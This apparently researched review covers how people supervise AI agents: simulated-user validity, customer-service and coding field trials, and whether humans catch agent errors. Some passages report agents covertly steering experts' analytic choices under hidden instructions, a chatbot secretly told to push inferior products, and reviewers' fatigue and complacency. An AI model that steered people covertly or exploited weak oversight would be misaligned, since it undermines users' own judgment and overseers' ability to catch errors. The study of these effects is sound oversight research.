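Missing constraints are the hardest for a user to notice, because the agent finishes almost as often as before and the result may look correct. In many cases the agents could have learned of the rule only by asking, so the 73-point drop does not mean that they knowingly broke rules.

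Huang and colleagues recorded when agents asked questions but did not answer them. They estimated the effect of answering by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete instructions. For example, suppose an agent asks questions in 20% of its runs, and those runs succeed 10% of the time. If the agent succeeds 70% of the time with complete instructions, the estimated gain in overall success from answering is 12 percentage points (20% of the 60-point difference).

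By this estimate, answering the agents' questions would mainly help them finish incomplete work and would leave most constraint violations in place. Agents seem to ask when they are stuck, but not when they can continue and perhaps shouldn't. They did worse with a missing goal than with an ambiguous one, but by the same estimate they would have done better with the missing goal if someone had answered their questions. This is probably because a missing goal prompts them to ask, while an ambiguous one lets them pick an interpretation and carry on.

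How often agents asked questions depended more on the harness, the software around the model, than on the model itself. A company that wants its agents to ask more questions may therefore do better to change the harness than to wait for a new model. The estimated benefits of asking are probably too high, because they assume that the user gives a complete answer and that the agent then does as well as if it had known everything from the start. A question asked late in a run may help less than that.

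### How well simulated users stand in for people

Simulated users don't get tired, misread a message or lose interest unless someone instructs them to act that way. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 people, using the same agent and the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The simulated users were more cooperative and more alike. They gave more information at the start and pushed back less often when the conversation went wrong. Many also rated the agent more favourably than people did.

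This matters for HAS-Bench because its retail, telecoms and airline tasks come from a successor to τ-bench. Human reviewers checked 79 of its scenarios for realism and found most of them sound, but they did not check whether the simulated users behaved like people. Wu and colleagues gave the simulated user three personalities in each domain, such as a sceptic or someone short of time, while keeping its information and authority the same. Success varied between personalities by 33 points on research tasks and 63 points in bargaining, although the human share of steps varied by no more than four points. Results can therefore depend heavily on who gives the help, even when the amount is nearly the same.

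Real people can also be less demanding than a simulated user who has the solution. Mozannar and colleagues had 12 people use Magentic-UI to run three tasks at once. Participants often edited the plan to add personal preferences, which GAIA's factual questions don't involve. One noticed that the agent was not taking aquarium prices from the official website, but said "I'm just gonna trust it". Another accepted five recipes out of six as "probably good enough".

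These differences can bias results in either direction. A cooperative simulated user can make an agent look better than it is, but in Collaborative Gym, pairs with a simulated user often left work unfinished, while real users persisted to the end. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's retail tasks. Simulation made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones, so researchers can't correct for it by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

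Comparisons between two kinds of help are more reliable than the success rates themselves, because the same simulated user takes part in both. For example, how talkative the user is affects HAS-Bench's 66.7% success rate more than its finding that approval prevents unauthorised actions better than clarification. But simulated users may represent some people better than others. Seshadri and colleagues found that theirs were the poorest substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so a design that works well in simulation could work less well for those users.

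## Randomised and field trials: time, output and quality

In a field trial, people use an agent in their ordinary work, so mistakes affect real customers and colleagues. If researchers randomly assign who gets the agent, they can separate its effect from differences between the people. Few such trials have tested agents, and most of the agents in them are already old.

### Supervising a customer-service agent

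*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, May 2026) reports a trial on Taobao, the main online marketplace of the Chinese company Alibaba. The trial ran in August 2024 with an agent developed in May 2024. Alibaba randomly selected 647 customer-service workers and gave the agent to 302 of them, while the other 345 answered every chat themselves. Wang and colleagues compared how each group's results changed between the two weeks before the agent was introduced and the 17 days after, using 680,676 chats.

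The agent handled only standardised requests, which made up 5.8% of chats. It identified the problem, asked follow-up questions and applied the company's standard procedures. Each of its chats was assigned to a worker, who could watch it and take over at any point while answering other customers. Workers had about three chats open at a time and could not follow every one closely, so two programs also monitored the agent's chats, one checking for requests that had moved beyond its abilities and the other for signs of frustration. Either program could pass the chat to the worker, who then finished it without returning it to the agent.

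| Chats | Duration | Repeat contacts within a week (points) | Customer rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible for the agent | −15% | +2.3* | −0.41 |
| Not eligible | −2% | +0.2* | +0.09 |
| All | −3% | +0.3* | +0.06* |

(An asterisk marks a result that is not statistically significant at the 5% level. The percentages convert the paper's logarithmic estimates, so the larger ones differ from those in its text.)

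Chats that the agent could handle became shorter, but customers rated them lower, though they rated only 17% of chats. The share of customers who came back with the same problem did not clearly change. That result is uncertain, because the share rose by a statistically significant 2.5 percentage points when Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis by hour instead of by day.

A shorter chat does not necessarily take less of the worker's time, because duration runs from the first message to the last, whoever is writing. Wang and colleagues do not report how long workers spent supervising the agent, but they do show that workers took over from it in 65% of its chats. Across all of the agent's chats, including those it finished alone, workers handled an average of about 40% of the exchanges with customers.

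### Which rescues worked

To see when intervention helped, Wang and colleagues matched each of the agent's chats with a similar one that a worker in the other group had handled from start to finish.

| How the worker came to take over | Share of the agent's chats | Duration | Repeat contacts (points) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program detected a request beyond the agent | 44% | +21% | +0.4* | −0.01* |
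| Program detected frustration | 9% | +50% | +6.0 | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in unasked | 12% | +10% | −3.2* | −0.52 |
| Worker never took over | 35% | −48% | −0.6* | −0.86 |

When a worker took over from the agent because of a technical problem, the chat took longer, but customers were as satisfied as if they had dealt with a person throughout. The worker usually stepped in after about three exchanges, before much had gone wrong. Frustration took longer to build up and detect, so when that was the reason for the takeover, the customer had typically been through about seven exchanges with the agent. The worker then had to deal with the customer's anger as well as the original problem.

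Workers also seemed to put less effort into these chats. They sent 8.9 messages after taking over, compared with 10.0 in technical rescues, and a language model that coded the transcripts rated them proactive in 44% of cases, compared with 57%. Their solutions were vaguer, though they showed about as much empathy. Wang and colleagues suggest that the workers saw little chance of recovery and gave up, which psychologists call learned helplessness. That may be true, but the difference is only about one message per chat, and an angry customer who leaves early would also shorten the chat. Workers also handled a smaller share of the exchanges, but this is even weaker evidence because a late takeover leaves fewer exchanges to handle.

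When workers stepped in unasked, they did so after about four exchanges, while customers were only moderately annoyed. Ratings fell by much less than in late interventions with upset customers, and workers put in about as much effort as they did on technical problems. Wang and colleagues conclude that the timing of an intervention matters more than who starts it.

However, the timing of the interventions was not random. The matching used what was known at the start, such as the topic, the tone of the customer's first message and the worker's past performance. It therefore compared customers who became angry with customers who began in the same mood, many of whom stayed calm. Some of the angry customers would have become angry with a human worker too, so the comparison probably exaggerates the harm from intervening late. Alibaba could measure the benefit of earlier intervention by randomly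 varying how readily the program raises an alert.

The chats that nobody took over have the opposite bias, because they were presumably the easiest. Yet their ratings were 0.86 points lower than those of similar chats with a person, even though customers did not return more often. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how the agent communicates. Weighted by number, these chats account for about two thirds of the total fall in ratings, and the late emotional rescues for less than a fifth. Improving how the agent communicates might therefore raise ratings more than improving the rescues.

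### The gain on other chats

Workers with the agent did better on the chats it did not handle. They switched away from each conversation less often and spent about six fewer seconds, out of roughly 200, on other things while it was open. Those chats became slightly shorter, and their ratings rose by 0.09 points. This fits the pooled finding that people and AI do better when they handle different parts of the work. Pay may also have contributed, because workers could earn a quality bonus on these chats, while their pay for agent-eligible chats depended only on volume.

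The gain of 0.09 points was small, but it applied to 94% of chats, which was enough to offset the large loss on the other 6%. If both effects stayed the same size as the agent took on more work, it would lower the average rating once it handled more than about 18% of chats. The trial can't show whether the effects would stay the same, because Alibaba gave the agent to all its workers the day after the trial ended.

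### An agent in place of a colleague

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly assigned 2,234 people to make ads for a think tank's annual report with either another person or an AI agent. The agent could write and edit text, send messages, choose pictures and make new ones with Dall-E 3, an image model from 2023. Only a person could submit the ad. The results below come from the paper's October 2026 revision, but the first version appeared in March 2025, so the agent is old.

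Human-agent pairs produced 50% more ads per worker than pairs of people, but 25% fewer ads per pair, because they had one worker instead of two. Nobody made ads alone, so the trial does not show whether people produce more with an agent than alone. Some of the gain per worker may have come from not having to coordinate with another person.

People working with an agent made 73% fewer direct edits to the text than people working with another person, but each sent 56% more messages, so much of their effort had shifted to directing their partner. A larger share of their messages contained instructions, suggestions and plans, while human pairs used more of theirs to build rapport and express concern. People also delegated 17% more work to an agent than to a human partner.

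The human-agent pairs wrote better text, but the human pairs produced better images. When people delegated more to the agent, their ads had better text but not better images, and were more repetitive. Human-agent pairs that kept their messages to the task made more and better ads, whereas social conversation was associated with higher output only in human pairs. Ju and Aral randomised the partner but not how people talked or how much they delegated, so the differences associated with conversation and delegation may not be causal. For example, people who are good at making ads may give clearer instructions.

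They then ran the ads on the social network X, where users saw them about 4.9 million times. Ads from the two kinds of team performed about equally well overall. Ads with better text got more clicks, and users who clicked spent longer reading the report. Ads with better images cost less per click, although the image result, at least, was not statistically significant. The gain in text quality and the loss in image quality may have cancelled each other out.

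### METR's trials with software developers

Between February and June 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial of AI in programming, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers to work on large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Because they listed the tasks first, nobody could make AI look productive by later splitting a job into smaller ones. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

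Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%. Among outside experts, economists predicted a saving of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers knew their projects so well that the AI could add little, and much of that knowledge was unwritten, so the AI lacked it. The projects were large, averaging over a million lines of code. The AI was unreliable enough that developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and over-optimism probably led them to use it where it did not help.

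In screen recordings, developers spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and 4% waiting for it. If the recorded tasks were typical, a job that took 100 minutes by hand took 119 with AI, including about 11 minutes of review and 5 of waiting. Without the review and waiting, the developers would still have been no faster than by hand, so review explains only part of the slowdown. They also spent time writing prompts and were idle more often.

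Differences in editors or code quality did not appear to explain the slowdown. Developers who used similar editors with and without AI were still 24% slower with it, and the quality of the submitted code looked similar. Some said AI made the work take less effort, which may help explain why they thought they had finished sooner.

These tools are now outdated, and METR began a second round with newer tools in August 2025. It recruited ten of the original developers and 47 others, who worked on more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026).

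| Developers | Period | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the original 16 | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the second round unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

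A trial can miss most of the benefit of an AI agent if developers withhold a few tasks. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take two hours with or without the agent, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand but two with the agent. The agent cuts the total from 38 hours to 20. If the developer withholds the tenth task, the measured saving is zero.

Time also became harder to measure, because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks assigned to the no-AI group, and one finished none of them. METR concludes that its estimates probably understate the speed-up. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a re-analysis, estimates a speed-up of about 20% after allowing for missing tasks and developers, using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a large effect.

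Workers' own estimates are much higher. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported increase in the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. People may use AI for quick jobs they would otherwise have skipped, which adds more speed than value. METR doubts the survey answers because developers in its first trial had misjudged AI's effect by about 40 percentage points.

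METR's latest approach randomises which AI model people use, so nobody has to give up AI. In the pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that trains a model. Some used Claude Opus 4.6 and others the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus users did in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. Counting only active time avoids the problem of people doing other work while they wait.

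The pilot does not show how long the job would have taken without AI, and it covers only one task with an easily measured result. METR therefore has no reliable estimate of how much faster developers work with today's agents than without AI. The 19% slowdown no longer applies to current tools, and the late-2025 estimates of 4% and 18% time savings were probably too low even then.

### Why the coding results disagree

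Other trials found gains with much older tools. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026) cites a 56% speed-up on one small task and a 26% rise in completed tasks across trials at three companies with 4,867 developers. METR's developers did worse in 2025 than people with earlier tools, so the difference must come from the people, the tasks or the way researchers measured the results, rather than from weaker AI.

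Familiarity probably explains some of the variation in results. The 56% result came from building a very basic web server, which Becker and colleagues note is unlike most software work and similar to much of the code that models learn from. Novices gained most in the company trials, and METR's developers slowed down more on the tasks they knew best. METR's second round fits this pattern less well. Some of the new developers worked on smaller and less mature projects, where AI should help more, yet the new group's estimated saving was smaller than the original developers', though the intervals overlap widely and the two groups may have held back different tasks.

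Better agents probably account for much of the change over time. The original developers went from a 19% slowdown to an 18% time saving within a year, although they had also had more practice and could withhold tasks. The Fable 5 pilot is cleaner evidence that the model matters, because participants were randomly assigned to models.

Delays in code review help explain why people can write code faster without their company releasing more software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) tracked 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026 and compared those that adopted AI coding tools earlier with those that adopted them later or not at all. After firms adopted agents, they produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests, which are bundles of changes submitted for review. Completed work items did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase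 of more than 12%. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent code back for changes more often. If reviewers can handle 100 submissions a week and already receive 100, another 23 will lengthen the queue without speeding up releases.

The study was not randomised, so firms that adopted agents early may have differed in other ways. Chen and Stratton checked whether work items had become larger, which would have hidden a real gain, and found no sign that they had.

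The findings also depend on which tools people used before. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) describes an observational study of software projects that adopted coding agents. Output rose sharply where the agent was the project's first AI tool, but barely changed where developers already had AI in their editors. In both cases, automatic checks gave about 18% more warnings and the code became 39% more complex. A firm that already uses AI assistants should therefore expect a smaller gain in speed from an agent than comparisons with no AI suggest, but may see the same decline in quality.

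Researchers also measure different things. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes in research on AI coding assistants, but a typical study used only five. METR's first trial counted the developer's own time, including changes made after review, but not the time the reviewer spent reading the code. A task can therefore look faster in such a trial even if it takes more of the team's time overall.

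## Whether the person catches the agent's mistakes

Longer reviews improve the work only if reviewers notice mistakes, and people tend to watch a reliable machine less closely than they should. Researchers call this automation complacency and studied it in cockpits and control rooms decades before language models. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) trace their worry about agents to what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. As a system becomes more capable, its operator loses skill and awareness of the situation, and is least prepared when the system most needs help. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency sets in when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, and that it affects experts as well as novices. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a test of 50 professional mammogram readers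 in which the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used a computer aid.

### Anthropic's trial of judgment calls

Some decisions have no wrong answer to catch. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand their work to an agent still decide what to measure and how to read ambiguous evidence. In October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* reported a randomised test of this assumption, in which 50 practitioners of causal inference, the estimation of cause and effect from data, were asked to analyse a dataset with the coding agent Claude Code. The model was Claude Opus 4.8, and the job took about an hour, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

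The client was a fictional farming cooperative with a voluntary advisory service. Its board wanted to extend the service if it raised farms' productivity by about 3% to 4%, and to stop it otherwise. The analysts faced four choices on the way to a recommendation, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

- measure yield per hectare, or yield relative to operating costs
- compare how enrolled and other farms changed over time, or compare their levels with a statistical adjustment
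- estimate the effect for enrolled farms, or for the whole membership
- count every farm equally, or give more weight to those that produce more

Both options in each decision were defensible, and the choice between them could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold. For each participant, a coin flip set which side the agent would favour in each of the four decisions, and a fifth flip set which side it would favour in the final recommendation. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, leave the data alone and change its mind if the data clearly supported the other side.

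| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Analytical decisions that matched the agent's side | 86% (50% by chance) |
| Cases where someone dropped a view they already held after the agent disagreed | 60% |
| Participants who repeated the agent's arguments when justifying their choices | 77% |
| Participants who mentioned the agent in any answer | 15% |
| Participants who rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's | 52% |

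The 86% overstates the agent's influence, because half the choices would have matched the agent's assigned side by chance. If the agent determined 72% of the choices and the rest split evenly, 86% would match. That agrees with the main estimate of Herdağdelen and colleagues, in which the agent's assigned side moved people's choices by 72 percentage points.

This is evidence that the analysts deferred to the agent, but it doesn't show how often they would have accepted something false, because choosing yield per hectare wasn't a mistake. If they had decided independently, the coin flip would not have affected their choices, since it had nothing to do with farming. Some may have found the agent's case convincing, which is a good reason to adopt it, but other participants heard an honest case for the opposite option and mostly adopted that.

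The direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and not statistically significant (p = 0.069). Each person made only one recommendation, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The agent also influenced the recommendation indirectly, through the estimate. In an exploratory analysis, the four earlier coin flips alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or stop the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Someone who checks only the last step of such an analysis does so after the agent has had most of its influence.

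A reader would not have noticed any of this from the written justifications. But the low rate of mentions doesn't prove that the analysts were unaware of the influence, because people asked to justify a statistical method normally give reasons for the method, not the name of whoever suggested it. Wright (2026) reports in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* that six participants correctly guessed that the study was about AI's influence on decisions, although none suspected a coin toss.

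Several features of the trial probably raised the 86%. The agent had instructions to take a side, and it rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other one. It stated its preference first on 77% of decisions, often before the person was likely to have one. On 39% of decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. They knew the methods but not the field, and an experienced farm economist might have had firmer views on how to measure productivity. According to KIberblick, Herdağdelen and colleagues also registered their analysis plan after the first 17 people had started.

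Agents without an assigned side also have preferences. In 91% of test runs, the agent picked the same five options. If two analysts used agents with the same preference and each followed it 86% of the time, they would agree 76% of the time, compared with 50% if they chose at random. A manager who treated their agreement as two independent opinions would be overconfident.

The agent may still have improved the analyses. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, compares the 50 participants with 11 others who worked without AI. It reports serious flaws in method or code in 55% of the analyses done without AI (about six of 11) and 6% of those done with it (about three of 50), with median times of 90 and 65 minutes. The group without AI was small, and the groups were not randomised. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”* (2026) reports that the 11 chose to work without AI, so they may have differed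 in skill or in how much time they were willing to spend. If the difference is real, the same agent removed coding mistakes and made most of the judgment calls, and a reviewer looking for mistakes would notice only the first effect.

### Finishing the work or checking it

In another October 2026 study, the agent's usual output did contain an error. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals at a large technology company, including data scientists, software engineers, product managers and designers, think aloud during a data-science hiring test. They had 30 minutes to use GitHub Copilot's agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to build a model that predicted which employees would leave.

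The dataset did not record who had left, as the instructions pointed out, so participants had to construct a stand-in. Without human guidance, the agent built the stand-in from the same variables it then used to make predictions, an error statisticians call label leakage. Suppose the agent labels everyone with few meetings and few emails as a leaver, then predicts leavers from their meetings and emails. The model will score over 90% because it reproduces the agent's own rule, but that score does not show whether it can predict who really leaves.

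Of the 15 notebooks that contained a model, 11 had this flaw, and none of their authors noticed. Four of those authors counted as experts, based on their self-rated data-science experience.

| How participants planned the work | People | Completeness | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted the instructions into the agent | 9 | 82% | 51% |
| Asked the agent questions | 6 | 38% | 50% |
| Explored the data and split up the problem | 5 | 18% | 65% |

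There is clear evidence that people who delegated more finished more. Ma and colleagues also conclude that these people were more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the evidence for that is weaker. Participants who understood their work well scored 62% on validity and the others scored 51%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Graders also skipped any item that a participant had not reached in the notebook, so people who built very little had fewer chances to make mistakes.

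Delegation had a clearer effect on what people knew afterwards. Participants who led more of the work could better explain how the label and the model had come about (rank correlation of 0.73). Two designers handed in complete notebooks but could not answer any questions about them. Experts scored 51% on understanding and novices 22%, but three of the eight experts scored zero. One of those three had passed the job to three subagents and ran out of time before looking at the result.

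The four participants who criticised the agent's output in detail were all experts, and they completed 16% of the task on average. The time limit makes checking look especially harmful to completion, because the company had originally given job applicants several days to do the task, without AI. People at work seldom face such a stark choice between checking the output and finishing the task, although a deadline can force it.

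People were poor judges of their own involvement. Seven of the 12 novices said they kept more control over an agent than they did in the session, and none said they kept less. Those who trusted AI more felt more confident in their notebooks, but their notebooks were no better than anyone else's. A firm that asks its staff how carefully they supervise agents should therefore expect them to overstate it.

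### How many errors people find

Participants in that study also reviewed a flawed plan and a flawed notebook without AI. They caught most of the planted errors that they could spot by reading. For example, 70% objected when the notebook left out everyone who had not adopted the software under study. But nobody noticed that another passage interpreted a negative correlation when the correlations printed above it were practically zero, as low as −0.005. To find that error, a reader had to compare the claim with the numbers, which is also what a user must do to catch web agents' unsupported claims.

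People can also actively check an agent's work and still miss the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants worked with an agent on tasks with silent defects. One task was to turn a member's approved, refunded and cancelled charges into a running total. In 23 of 71 cases, participants made only generic checks, such as rerunning the example provided or asking the agent to check its code without saying what to look for. Rerunning an example that contains no refunds won't reveal a mistake in how the code handles them.

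*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of measurements. The researchers collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was being deceptive. Three people judged each item, and their most common answer counted. Some people worked unaided, some chose among three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet, shown in random order, and some worked through subtasks that Google's Gemini had mostly filled in.

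| Accuracy of the human answer | Unaided | Three candidates from Sonnet | Subtasks from Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Items that Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | n/a |
| Items that Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | n/a | 21.8% |
| Detailed plans that were unsafe | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |

With AI help, people did better on items the model had right and much worse on items it had wrong. These effects nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy hardly changed. The second effect matters more for oversight, because correct answers don't need a human to confirm them. The share of all items on which a person could have corrected Sonnet fell from 12.7% to about 7%.

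In the earlier seven-step example, a person who caught 37% of the mistakes would raise the success rate of a 90%-reliable agent from 48% to 63%. A person who caught 21% would raise it to only 56%, compared with 95% for an attentive partner. The two catch rates come from judgments of whole answers rather than individual steps, so these results illustrate the size of the loss and don't forecast it. Shi and colleagues also caution that their comparison between aided and unaided groups is observational.

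Offering people alternative answers did little to help them catch Sonnet's mistakes. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another of its three candidates was right, people chose the right one only 11% of the time on items about deception and 16% on items about values. Picking at random would have been right about a third of the time. People could not see which answer Sonnet preferred, so its preferred answer was presumably more persuasive on its face.

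An adviser designed to mislead can do more damage. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises a randomised experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues with 233 people, published in September. Some participants consulted a chatbot with secret instructions to promote an inferior option, such as a fitness tracker that locks the buyer into a subscription. Preferences for the inferior options rose by up to 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios, and most participants still called the adviser helpful. The participants were making their own choices, not checking an agent's work, but the result shows that user satisfaction is poor evidence of good advice.

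### Remedies that researchers have tried

Paying people for correct answers makes them somewhat better at resisting wrong AI advice. In *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people, using difficult questions on which the AI's advice was deliberately wrong. Participants could decline to answer, but those with access to the advice almost never did. They were right about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident. When the researchers rewarded correct answers and penalised wrong ones, participants sought the advice less, followed it less and answered more accurately. They still said "I don't know" far less often than people who had no AI, so carelessness can't be the whole explanation.

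A better display of the agent's work can speed up checking without making it safe. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 people found errors faster with a new interface for reading a computer-use agent's record of its actions, but when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent had been right. An interface that makes checking feel thorough may lead people to stop sooner. Twelve people are too few to settle this, but the result is a reason for caution about judging an interface by how much users like it.

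AI checkers have missed the same kind of error that people miss. Two of Ma and colleagues' participants used AI to check their work. One had agents criticise each other, and the other asked the agent whether its notebook met all the requirements. Both notebooks were complete, but both had label leakage that went unmentioned. The researchers also used a 2026 OpenAI model to help with grading, and they corrected 15 of its 160 scores, mostly because it sometimes missed the leakage even though leakage was on the grading rubric. That error rate is low, so an AI checker may be useful for most items on a list, but a person may still need to check the hardest one.

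People tend to follow the model's answer, so Shi and colleagues tried collecting answers from both the person and the model and letting software choose between them. A perfect chooser would have been right on 78.0% of items, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. Across 260 configurations, the best rule tested in each averaged 0.3 points worse than using only the better of the two sources. The people and the models made different mistakes, but their stated confidence was a poor guide to which of them was wrong.

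Reducing the number of bad actions that reach the person may be easier than improving the person's ability to spot them. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of methods for overseeing computer-use agents, which found that the choice of method affected how often users encountered problematic actions more than how well they corrected them.

For judgment calls, Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents present the best argument for each option, or ask for the person's view before giving their own. KIberblick advises readers to write down which way they lean before they prompt the agent. The trial gives that advice only modest support, because people who had already taken a side gave it up in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed. But they had not written their opinions down, and they might have kept them more often if the agent had argued for both sides.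 No trial has tested either suggestion directly.

### Whether agents wear down their overseers

The studies so far measure what people miss in a session of an hour or two. In an August 2026 position paper, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that the problem gets worse over time, because "oversight degrades the overseer". They say the user of an agent has to pursue their own goal while also approving actions, judging whether each is safe, and keeping track of a plan that changes as it runs. The agent produces its reasoning, commands and results faster than anyone can read them. Faced with a stream of permission requests, people stop considering each one, which the paper calls approval fatigue.

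People who delegate gather evidence and question assumptions less often, so they get less practice at the skills oversight requires. Beginners may never learn enough to take over. Mitchell and colleagues add that companies train models partly on human feedback, so a tired overseer's careless approval could reinforce the behaviour in the next model. They blame the design of current systems more than the users, because developers measure speed and accuracy and then tell people to double-check the output without giving them a practical way to do it.

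In its research on how people use agents, Anthropic takes the more optimistic view that a person can oversee an agent well without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters. By that standard, someone who lets the agent run and occasionally stops it may be supervising it well. Experienced users interrupt more often than beginners.

Both positions imply that asking for approval before every action achieves little. They disagree about the person who stays in reserve. Anthropic's view depends on that person noticing the right moment to step in and knowing what to do, but Bainbridge argued that long stretches of successful automation undermine both abilities.

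Some evidence supports Anthropic's position. Taobao's customer-service workers could not follow every chat, yet ratings suffered much less when they stepped in unasked than when they stepped in late. CowPilot's users also recovered from most of their agent's failures. In both cases the problem was visible, because the customer was irritated or the agent kept scrolling up and down the same page. A rising interruption rate is weaker evidence, because it shows that people are still willing to stop the agent but not how many errors they let pass between interruptions.

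Being able to intervene helps much less when nothing looks wrong. Every participant in Anthropic's own trial could overrule the agent at any point, but they seldom did, although the agent's choices in that trial were at least defensible. The 11 people who produced leaky models could also have intervened, but they saw a finished notebook with a high accuracy score and had no reason to think they needed to.

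The claim about lost skill has some experimental support, mainly for people who are still learning. In a randomised trial with 52 developers, Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) found that AI assistance lowered scores on a comprehension test, except when people asked it for explanations instead of delegating the work. This fits the low understanding Ma and colleagues found among heavy delegators. Neither study followed experienced people for long enough to see whether they lose skills they already had. For evidence of such loss, Mitchell and colleagues rely mostly on research into chatbots and other kinds of automation, along with developers' reports that reviewing an agent's code leaves them distant from it.

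A direct test would measure the share of errors that the same reviewers catch before and after several months of working with agents. An employer could plant a few known errors in the agents' output each month and record how many the reviewers catch, including some errors they can find only by checking a claim against the data.

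## Whole projects: what agents finish alone and what people add

Several benchmarks now test agents on whole commissions, such as a floor plan or an animated advertisement. They measure how often an agent working alone produces finished files that a client would accept, and so how much is left for a person to do.

### Freelance commissions

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects already completed by professionals, mostly freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. Each project includes the brief, the input files and the professional's result. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. One project was a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, with a recorded voiceover as the only input. Another was a bathroom redesign that required a floor plan, furniture layouts and realistic images, based on a scanned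 plan, photographs and measurements.

The agent receives the brief and the files and works alone. Three people then compare its result with the professional's, and the majority decides whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, reached 2.5%. The July 2026 figures come from the two organisations that run the benchmark, the Center for AI Safety (*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*) and Scale AI (*Remote Labor Index (RLI)*). The November figures come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

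| Agent | Date | Automation rate | Projects, of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

With 240 projects, the 95% interval around the newest score is about 35% to 47%, so the lead over the other models is not due to chance.

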